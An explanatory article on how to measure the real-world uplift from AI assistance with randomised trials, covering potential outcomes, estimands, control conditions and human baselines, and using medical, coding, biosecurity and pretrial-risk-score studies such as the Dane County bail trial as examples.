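# How to measure the real-world effect of AI assistance against a credible human baseline

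## What it means to measure the effect of AI assistance

Measuring the effect of AI assistance means estimating how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve. Researchers call this change uplift, and they call studies that estimate it human uplift studies. Uplift can be positive, zero or negative. Most of these studies are experiments that compare the results of people who get the AI with the results of people who do not. Two claims about current AI depend on this kind of evidence: that it helps people do dangerous things, such as making biological weapons, and that it makes workers more productive. Both are about the difference between what people do with the AI and what the same people would have done without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so most methods in this field exist to provide a believable substitute for it.

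Developers use benchmarks to score a model working alone on a fixed set of questions or tasks, so benchmark scores don't measure the effect of assistance. A model may score well alone and still change little when a person uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in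 fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without the models had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than they did.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. When a model did suggest the right condition, users often did not include it in their answers. Bean and colleagues also reran the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients scored better than the human users, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

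All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better with the same users. Access to a model can also help a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. No one could have told from language models' medical exam scores alone which of the two results to expect.

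### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians set the problem out in terms of potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. Every person $i$ has two of them: $Y_i(1)$, the result with the AI, and $Y_i(0)$, the result without it. The effect on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and the average effect over $n$ people is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\}.$$

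But a study reveals only one of the two results for each person. The table below gives invented scores for ten people on a task marked out of 20, including the scores that a researcher could not observe in a real study. The last two columns show one random assignment and the scores a researcher would record.

| Person | Score without AI | Score with AI | Effect | Assigned to | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
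| Ana | 16 | 17 | +1 | AI | 17 |
| Ben | 15 | 17 | +2 | no AI | 15 |
| Chloe | 14 | 15 | +1 | no AI | 14 |
| Dev | 13 | 15 | +2 | AI | 15 |
| Eva | 12 | 11 | −1 | no AI | 12 |
| Finn | 9 | 13 | +4 | AI | 13 |
| Gita | 8 | 11 | +3 | no AI | 8 |
| Hugo | 7 | 10 | +3 | AI | 10 |
| Iris | 6 | 9 | +3 | no AI | 6 |
| Jon | 5 | 7 | +2 | AI | 7 |

The true average effect is 2 points: the mean is 10.5 without the AI and 12.5 with it. Suppose people choose for themselves whether to use the AI. If the five strongest use it, users average 15 and non-users 7, so the AI seems to add 8 points. If the five weakest use it because they need the help, users average 10 and non-users 14, so the AI seems to lower scores by 4 points. The AI and the people are the same in both cases, but the difference in who uses it makes the apparent effect four times the true one in the first case and reverses its sign in the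 second.

Now a lottery picks the five people who get the AI. In the draw shown, the AI group averages 12.4 and the others 11.0, a difference of 1.4. Another draw would give a different result, but the average difference over all 252 ways to split ten people into two groups of five is exactly 2, the true effect. Random assignment makes strong and weak people equally likely to land in either group, so the comparison is right on average even though half the scores are missing. An experiment that assigns people this way is called a randomised trial.

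A single draw can be inaccurate even when the method is right on average. With ten people, the estimates range from −4 to 8 and typically miss the true effect by about 2.3 points, which is more than the effect itself. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the draw in the table, the standard calculation gives roughly −4 to +7, which is too wide to show whether the tool helps or harms.

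A simulation in Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the same point with 500 imaginary patients and a harmful treatment whose true average effect is about −0.5. A "perfect" doctor knows how each patient will respond and treats only those who will not be worse off. The treated patients' average outcome is then 2.17 higher than that of the untreated, and anyone who mistook this difference for the treatment's effect would recommend it to everyone. When a "clueless" doctor decides by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect.

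Testing the same person twice does not help either. Ding points out that the same person at two different times counts as two units, each with one result missing. A programmer who fails at a task on Monday and succeeds with an AI on Tuesday might have succeeded on Tuesday without it.

The notation also relies on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that a person's result does not depend on whether anyone else gets the tool. This fails when colleagues share what the AI told them, a problem statisticians call interference. The second is that "with the AI" always means the same thing, which fails if the developer updates the model during the study.

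### What a trial has to specify

Before calculating a difference, researchers have to define the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The definition states whose outcome is measured, which outcome, and what it is compared with. Since 2019, international guidance for clinical trials has called for this definition to include five elements. *Are estimands being correctly used?*, a review of British research protocols, lists them as the treatments compared, the population, the outcome measure, the summary (such as a difference in averages), and a rule for handling events such as a patient giving up the treatment.

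The control condition, meaning what a study's comparison group may use, affects the meaning of the result more than readers tend to notice. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the comparison group could use anything they would ordinarily turn to at home. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the comparison group used an older AI model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, gave participants eight hours to make a piece of model-training code run faster and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with the newer model reached the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That number compares one AI with another, so it does not measure what either adds to a person working without AI. Medical trials have the same difficulty when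 control groups receive "usual care". The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that trial reports describe what that care consisted of, so that readers can judge how far it differs from their own.

Some people given the AI in a trial will ignore it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the tool. Excluding those who ignored it would bring back self-selection, since people who persist with a tool are rarely a random sample. Estimating the complier effect, which is the effect on people who use the tool if and only if they are assigned to it, requires further assumptions.

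Researchers group the ways a trial can mislead under three kinds of validity, including internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the observed difference among the people studied. It is weakened when people in the control group secretly use a chatbot. External validity is whether the result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. It is weakened when the people studied differ from the people the claim is about. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR trial that more and more software developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the estimated speed-up smaller than the true one.

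Construct validity is how well a study's interventions and measures match the concepts in its claim. A written quiz on laboratory procedure may be a poor measure of whether someone could carry the procedure out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a problem specific to AI, that the tool can raise a score through fluency or length alone. A trial whose scores rose this way could be flawlessly randomised and still fail to show that anyone had become more capable.

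### Algorithmic advice before language models

Courts and police forces met these problems earlier, with much simpler software. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely discussed American example, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine facts, mostly the person's age, past convictions and missed court dates, to produce three separate scores for failing to appear, new crime and new violent crime. A separate framework combines the scores with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

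A field experiment is needed because judges are free to decide for themselves how to use the score. Many studies had examined whether such scores were accurate and whether they were racially biased, but an accurate score changes nothing if judges disregard it or already know what it contains. Imai and colleagues note that earlier work on how judges respond to the scores relied on observational data or on hypothetical cases in surveys. Court experiments did have a precedent, though, in Manhattan and Philadelphia, where researchers had tested the effect of bail guidelines decades earlier. The trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the score in some cases and withheld it in others.

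A predictive policing system forecasts where crime is likely to happen or, in some versions, who is likely to be involved. Place-based systems divide a city into small cells, fit a statistical model to records of past crime and mark the cells with the highest predicted risk. Commanders then decide whether to send patrols there. An accurate forecast can still be useless if officers already knew about the places it marks or if patrols there make no difference. Officers also record more of some offences where they patrol more, so a forecast can help produce the data that later seem to confirm it. Because checking predictions against records could not show whether the software reduced crime, researchers and police departments ran trials that used forecasts in some districts or on some days and the usual practice in the rest.

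### Who relies on uplift studies

More institutions now ask the same question about language models. Developers use uplift studies when judging whether a model is safe to release. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model, includes two biology uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Independent evaluators such as METR also run uplift studies. The European Union lists them as an example evaluation method in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its Code of Practice (republished by the Future of Life Institute), which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act.

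These institutions do not all use "uplift" to mean the same thing. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the UK's AI Safety Institute has framed uplift studies as a way to assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term for any increase in human performance from access to AI. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The phrase "significant uplift" in a safety document is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the control condition.

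Much of the practical knowledge about running these studies is unpublished. To collect it, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a project led from RAND, interviewed people who had run such studies or were running one. They started with published researchers and asked each interviewee to suggest others. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions and only one worked at an AI company, so the sample barely represents the developers whose release decisions depend most on this evidence.

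The interviews covered 16 studies. All but one were randomised trials comparing people with access to a language model to people without it. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven looked at least partly at how far AI could help an attacker in the worst case. Nine had been published and four were under review. The teams did not expect to publish the other three, for security or commercial reasons, so the published literature will be missing part of the evidence.

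Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a trial of 110 people is split evenly and about half of each group succeeds at a yes-or-no task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 19 percentage points either side of the estimate. A typical trial could therefore miss an effect that a government or a developer would care about. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, so it is unclear how well their participants represent the attackers or workers in question.

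The practitioners' main complaint was that trials are poorly suited to studying AI assistance. A trial needs a stable treatment and a clear comparison group, but Paskov and colleagues heard repeatedly that models change during a study, that participants differ widely in their skill with AI and keep improving, and that ordinary performance "without AI" is changing as the tools spread.

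## Choosing the effect to estimate and the human baseline

The effect of an AI system depends on who uses it and what they would use otherwise. It may greatly help a novice who would otherwise have only a textbook, but barely help a specialist who already uses another model. A clear comparison therefore starts with choosing which two conditions to compare. The table lists five possible comparisons and decisions that each one informs.

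| Comparison | What the difference shows | Decisions it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI and person alone | Uplift from the AI | Whether a model needs safeguards before release; whether to buy a tool for staff who have none |
| AI alone and person alone | Whether the AI could do the task in the person's place | Whether to automate the task |
| Person with AI and AI alone | Whether the person adds anything | Whether to keep a person in the process |
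| Person with new AI and person with last year's AI | Marginal effect of the new model | Whether to upgrade; whether releasing the new model adds risk |
| Person with AI and person with an expert's help | How well the AI substitutes for an expert | Whether a shortage of expertise still holds attackers back; whether to go on paying an adviser |

For studies of dangerous uses, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. If $H$, $A$ and $HA$ are the average results in these conditions, two ratios follow:

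$$U = \frac{HA}{H}, \qquad S = \frac{HA}{\max(H, A)}.$$

$U$ is uplift expressed as a ratio. $S$ exceeds 1 only if people and AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose 20% of people complete a task alone, the AI alone completes it in 70% of attempts, and 60% of people complete it with the AI. Then $U$ is 3, but $S$ is about 0.86 because the AI succeeds more often alone than people do with its help. A developer who tested only people with and without the AI would miss that an attacker could do better by leaving the work to the AI. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, where the models alone did far better than the people using them, $S$ was below 0.37.

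A ratio also hides how common success is. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give $U = 5$. If nobody succeeds alone, $U$ is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, this can easily happen by chance. If a quarter of all unaided people could do the task, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 6% of the time.

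Some safety decisions depend on what an AI can do alone, rather than on uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities oblige the company to add safeguards. One way for a model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached this level. A trial with human participants could not have settled whether it had. The framework's "High" level for AI self-improvement instead requires a comparison with expert help. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the same researchers in 2024. A direct test would need one group of researchers with 2024 tools, one with those tools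 and a human engineer, and one with the AI.

### What makes a human baseline credible

A control condition belongs to one study, while a human baseline is the reference point for a claim and may have to serve for many studies. Paskov and colleagues draw this distinction because a study can get one right and the other wrong. One researcher they interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Random assignment makes the comparison sound for students, but it doesn't make their unaided work a baseline for the profession.

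For misuse claims the gap is wider, because researchers can't recruit terrorists and instead use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define the people a study represents by their skill in the subject and their skill with AI, then report how closely the recruits in each group match that description. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore measure their current abilities accurately but give too low an estimate for a decision about a model that people will use for years. Willingness to take part also matters, as METR learned when software developers turned down its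 trial.

Pay affects how hard people try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that 83 of 97 papers mentioned base pay and 47 of 88 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. In one of the studies, participants received a dollar for taking part and could earn two more. Someone with so little at stake has little reason to persist with a difficult problem, so the unaided score may reflect boredom more than ability. If the AI also makes the work more pleasant, the people who have it may try harder, and the measured effect will include their extra effort. Researchers can check this by recording how long each group actually works. Larger rewards bring effort closer to that of a determined attacker or a paid professional, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

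The time limit can make a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. If a task takes a person three days alone and one day with an AI, then under a two-day limit everyone with the AI succeeds and everyone else fails, while under a four-day limit both groups succeed and the AI appears to make no difference. Trials have used very different limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which novices had up to 160 hours over eight weeks. An attacker might have longer. A two-day limit exaggerates the AI's importance if unaided people would have succeeded in a fortnight, and hides the AI's effect if the task takes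 a month even with its help.

A small baseline group also makes the estimate of uplift imprecise. If four out of eight people succeed unaided, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 16% to 84%. Even if we knew that exactly 80% succeed with the AI, the uplift ratio could be anywhere from slightly below 1 to about 5. The published misuse studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list include one with eight participants per condition and one with ten.

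A weak baseline can still support a claim that a model lacks a skill, though not a claim that the model has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below them very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score shows only that harder tests are needed. "Better than humans" means little unless the developer says which humans, and whether the model was compared with their average or their best. For misuse, the best often matter more, since a single capable attacker may be enough.

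### What the control group may use

A study has to list the tools that its control group may use, because "without AI" has become harder to define. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and code editors complete whole functions. The boundary was unclear even before that. One researcher reminded Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before they had GitHub's AI assistant Copilot.

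Invented numbers show how much depends on that list. Suppose that the following shares of a group would complete a task:

- 20% with the internet and no AI of any kind
- 45% with the internet as it is, including AI answers in search results and free chatbots
- 50% with the best model already on sale
- 55% with a new model

The new model's effect is 35, 10 or 5 percentage points, depending on the control condition. All three figures are correct, but they measure different effects.

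Comparing AI assistance with an internet without AI gives the largest estimate and shows what AI in general has changed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used this baseline in a laboratory trial with novices. The researchers used firewalls to block all the language-model tools they knew of, including AI summaries in search engines. The control group could use search engines, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. They could not ask anyone for help by email or chat. Novices outside the trial could, so the control group's results may understate what people can do without AI. The AI group also received training in using language models, so the trial measured the combined effect of access and training. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to train both groups or neither, and give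 both the same interface with the AI features switched off for the control group.

This is also the closest practical match to the rule for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. No trial can restore the internet of that year. A firewall removes chatbots but leaves five years of newer papers and videos, as well as web pages written with AI. An open internet can also spoil the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a few participants found published test questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the tests.

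If the control group uses the internet as it is, the result shows what people would gain from being given the tool today. That is useful to a hospital or an employer deciding whether to provide it. It is a poor guide to whether AI helps at all, because the control group already has access to some AI. In the invented example, an employer would see a gain of 10 points and might conclude that AI matters little, even though AI has more than doubled success across the whole population. The measured gain will also shrink as free tools improve, even if the product stays the same.

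If the control group can use existing models, the study measures what the new model adds to them. This suits a developer whose competitors already sell something similar, since attackers could still use the existing models if the developer withheld its own. It does not suit a government asking whether AI as a whole has made an attack more likely. Researchers who need both answers can run several control groups, but each extra group raises the cost of the study or leaves fewer people in every group.

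### AI in general and one new model

AI can have a large effect even when each new model adds little. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios that Anthropic published for a virus reconstruction task: 1.97 for people using Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for people using the older Opus 4. Both models nearly doubled scores, but scores with Opus 4.5 were only about 8% higher than with Opus 4.

If each of five models in a row improves results by a factor of 1.2 over its predecessor, together they improve them by a factor of about 2.5, yet a developer that reacts only to a factor of 1.5 over the previous model would never react. One interviewee of Paskov and colleagues compared this to the boiling frog. A baseline with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021, avoids this problem but becomes harder to reproduce every year. OpenAI may also change its baseline, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting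 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

Estimating a marginal effect requires a fixed treatment as well as a fixed control. Halfway through the study of computer-based biology tasks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the researchers let participants use it. Only 11% did, and the researchers found no significant impact on the results. Even so, the study estimates the effect of a changing set of models, which is realistic but provides little evidence about any one of them.

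A US export control directive made a cleaner test possible when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the ban. It measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within seven days, and compared how this share changed with how it changed among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

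The claim in the title is stronger than the merge rate can support. The Fable 5 users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, so a merge rarely meant that anyone else had judged the work. The study makes a large rise in the merge rate unlikely, but Fable 5 could still have improved the code or let developers attempt harder changes. METR's trial on a fixed research task, where the outcome had no such ceiling, did find a speed-up from Fable 5. Everyone in Hua's comparison had a strong AI throughout, so the result does not show whether AI helps programmers compared with having none.

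### Which tasks to count

People who get an AI change what they work on, so a productivity study must also choose which kind of uplift to measure. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note METR published in May 2026, separates three. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster the AI makes the work people would have chosen without it. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they choose with the AI would have taken without it. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output becomes after they have rearranged their time.

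Let $t_j^0$ and $t_j^1$ be the hours that task $j$ takes without and with AI, and let $x_j^0$ and $x_j^1$ be how many times the person does it in each case. If $u$ is the value of everything the person produces, then

$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}, \qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}.$$

In METR's example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

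The old work of four documents and four pull requests would take six hours with the AI instead of eight, an uplift of $8/6$, or +33%. The new work would have taken twelve hours without the AI instead of eight, an uplift of $12/8$, or +50%. The uplift in value lies between these two figures and depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or +41%.

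The gap widens when AI speeds up tasks more unevenly. In METR's more extreme example, a document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request falls from five hours to one. With the same formula for value, the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each. An accurate report on this engineer could therefore give the uplift as +67% on old tasks ($8/4.8$), +200% on new tasks ($24/8$) or +124% in value.

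Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that value falls between the other two measures if the person has a fixed amount of time, knows how long each task takes with and without AI, and divides the time to produce the most value. The proof also requires that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

With the AI, the engineer in the first example could do 33% more of the old mix of work in the same eight hours. If the engineer chooses a different mix, it must be at least as valuable as that, so value rises by at least 33%. Without the AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of every part of the new mix in eight hours. The engineer preferred the old mix, which must therefore have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, so value rises by at most 50%.

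These assumptions often fail. METR notes that people divide their time according to the speed-up they perceive, which may be wrong, and that they may use an AI for practice rather than for immediate results. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that the AI speeds up documents, and spends six hours on them and two on pull requests. The day's work is now six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. Uplift is only +25% on new tasks, compared with +33% on old tasks, and value rises by just 22%. Such mistakes are realistic, since *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. In one of its experiments, participants required to use AI on early tasks were more likely to choose it for later ones.

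Even when the ordering holds, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but by their account the value is modest, since the apps weren't worth building when they took months. That argument shows only that each app was worth less than months of work, and it could still be worth several weeks. They suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while economic growth stays modest.

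A study's design determines what it measures. If researchers fix the tasks before anyone considers using AI, they measure uplift on old tasks. If participants choose their tasks knowing that they may use AI, the result is closer to uplift on new tasks. Only an outcome such as profit measures value directly. The mix of work can also shift from one model to the next. Hua found that among developers who switched to newer Claude models, the share of pull requests in their own projects rose from 64.3% to 74.5%.

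### Writing the estimand down

All these choices fit into one sentence, which researchers should write before they recruit anyone. The template below adapts a form that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers for reporting results, and adds a rule for people who drop out or ignore the tool:

> We will estimate the [difference or ratio] in [outcome] on [tasks] over [period] between [people] assigned to [AI model, version and tools] and those assigned to [control condition]. We will handle people who quit, ignore the tool or break the rules by [rule].

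For the claim that a new model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, the sentence might read:

> The effect to estimate is the difference between two groups in the percentage of people who complete a harmless stand-in procedure within eight weeks. Participants are adults with a science degree, no laboratory experience and at least a year of regular chatbot use. One group is assigned to use the new model with its safeguards removed, plus the internet, and the other to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. Everyone stays in their assigned group, and anyone who quits counts as a failure.

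A study whose control group has no AI measures the effect of having a capable model. To find out what releasing that model would add, researchers would instead give the control group the best model already available to the public.

For the claim that AI makes a company's programmers more productive, it might read:

> The effect to estimate is the ratio of average hours per task over three months between the company's software developers assigned to work with no generative AI and those assigned to one named version of a coding assistant. The tasks are ones the developers listed before learning their group and would have chosen without AI. Everyone stays in their assigned group, and an abandoned task counts as 40 hours.

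The result would be an uplift on old tasks. If the developers divide their time well, the gain in value is at least as large as that uplift, but the study would have to measure a different outcome to detect it.

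## Randomising advice case by case: the Dane County bail trial

Most uplift trials randomly assign people to groups. When one official decides many similar cases, researchers can randomly assign the cases instead, so the same person works with the tool in some and without it in others. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor risk score for people awaiting trial. The printed advice changed bail decisions, but the lab detected no change in crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

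### How the trial worked

Anyone still in jail after an arrest in Dane County goes before a court official called a commissioner, usually within about two days. The hearing takes three to seven minutes. The commissioner can grant a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return to court, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving. The commissioner can also add conditions such as monitoring.

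Employees in the clerk's office scored every case, whichever group it was in. Imai's (2025) talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* lists the points for the risk of a new crime: a pending charge adds 3, being 22 or younger adds 2, and a past misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed court date add 1 each. Someone with all four has 7 points, which converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The recommendation to the commissioner is either a signature bond or cash bail.

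A clerk numbered the cases in order as they entered the system, and the last digit decided the group. If the digit was even, employees printed the scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation, and gave copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. If it was odd, the software blocked printing and nobody received a copy (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). Everyone at the hearing could see the case number, so anyone could notice a missing printout. The lab wanted a simple rule because a fault could have delayed hearings and kept people in jail.

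An odd-even rule is weaker than a lottery because anyone who knows the last number can predict the next case's group. In Dane County only the clerk knew which number was coming, and Imai and colleagues report that the two groups had similar backgrounds. A researcher starting today could easily have software draw a random number for each case.

Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the lab followed each case for two years. The county made other changes around the same time. It shortened the wait for a first hearing in 2016, stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant in June 2017, and began sending text-message reminders to everyone on its monitoring programme in May 2018. Comparing court records from before and after the score's introduction would have mixed its effect with the effects of these reforms. The comparison between odd and even cases remained fair because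 the reforms applied to both groups.

Greiner and colleagues also considered assigning people rather than cases. They instead assigned cases by whether the case number was odd or even, so someone arrested twice could have a printout in one case but not the other. A commissioner who remembered the first printout could then guess much of what a second would have contained. The researchers accepted this because everyone could see and check the case numbers, and because the developers of the assessment had also treated each hearing as a separate event.

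Assigning people instead of cases would not have stopped the commissioner from learning how the scores worked. Jason Hanson, who conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, told the lab that he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he began to apply the tool's scoring logic in those cases, the comparison understates how much the tool changed his decisions. Although the trial covered thousands of cases, it provides limited evidence about other officials because he handled most of them.

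### What the printout changed

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gave the county the final results in January 2024. Having the printout moved the commissioner's decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received signature bonds when he had the printout, against 58% when he did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which 30% received with the printout and 19% without it.

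An average over all cases can hide such a change. Imai's talk includes counts from interim data on 1,891 first arrests, in which the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases with the printout and 70% without it. When the recommendation was cash bail, he set bail in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without. When it was a signature bond, he granted one in 89% of cases with the printout and 85% without. These two shifts cancelled out in the total, so the overall share of signature bonds was almost the same with the printout (74.4%) as without it (74.8%).

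Outcomes barely differed between the two groups. Police arrested or cited 28% of people in the printout group for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They concluded that the system "had no effect", but a null result can't establish that. In the interim data, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on new crime ran from about −5 to +3 percentage points. The full data would narrow that range but not eliminate it.

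In the interim data, Imai and colleagues found that the printout might make decisions more lenient for women, regardless of their risk, and stricter for men with high scores. Only 400 of the cases involved women. Women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the printout and 79% without it, a difference of about 5 points with a margin of error of nearly 8.

Hanson thought the printout was helping. He told Greiner and colleagues, "It's the best tool I have," and said he would be astonished if it made no difference to crime, missed court dates or time in jail. He was right that it influenced him, but his confidence was poor evidence of its effect on those outcomes, because he could not see from his own hearings what the same people would have done after a different decision.

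### Why better advice might not reduce crime

Danser and colleagues offered two explanations, both of which they called best guesses. One is that the scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones. People with higher scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often. This evidence is indirect, because the lab calculated these rates among people who had spent at least a day out of jail. If the high scorers most likely to miss court stayed in jail, the score would look weaker than it was.

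The other explanation is that the bail decision rarely changed what people did. The lab estimated that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave after one decision, such as a signature bond, but not after a stricter one, such as low cash bail. The rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

A classification that Imai and colleagues use shows how much this matters. They call a case safe if the person would commit no new crime under either decision, risky if the person would commit one under both, and preventable if the person would commit one only after the lenient decision. They assume that the stricter decision never causes a crime. This could be wrong if, for example, someone stole to replace the bail money. Under that assumption, the printout can change the crime rate only through preventable cases:

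$$\text{change in crime rate} = -\,(\text{share preventable}) \times (\text{rise in cash bail among them}).$$

Suppose 5% of cases are preventable, and the printout raises the use of cash bail among them by 13 percentage points, the same as the fall in signature bonds at a score of 5. The crime rate would then fall by $0.05 \times 0.13$, or 0.65 percentage points, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect. Even if the advice identified every preventable case and the commissioner always followed it, the crime rate could not fall by more than 5 percentage points.

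The county's best next step depends on which explanation is right. A more accurate score could help if the scores were the problem. But if bail seldom changes behaviour, no score would help much at this hearing, and the money might do more good spent on court reminders or supervision, if those work. The county has not announced a choice between these options. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* accepts the findings and still describes the assessment as something commissioners may use.

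### The Iowa trials

The lab started similar trials in two Iowa counties, Polk in January 2018 and Linn that July. Polk County assigned cases by booking number, while Linn County assigned people by an identification number so that someone arrested again stayed in the same group. The lab planned two years of assignment and two years of follow-up in each county.

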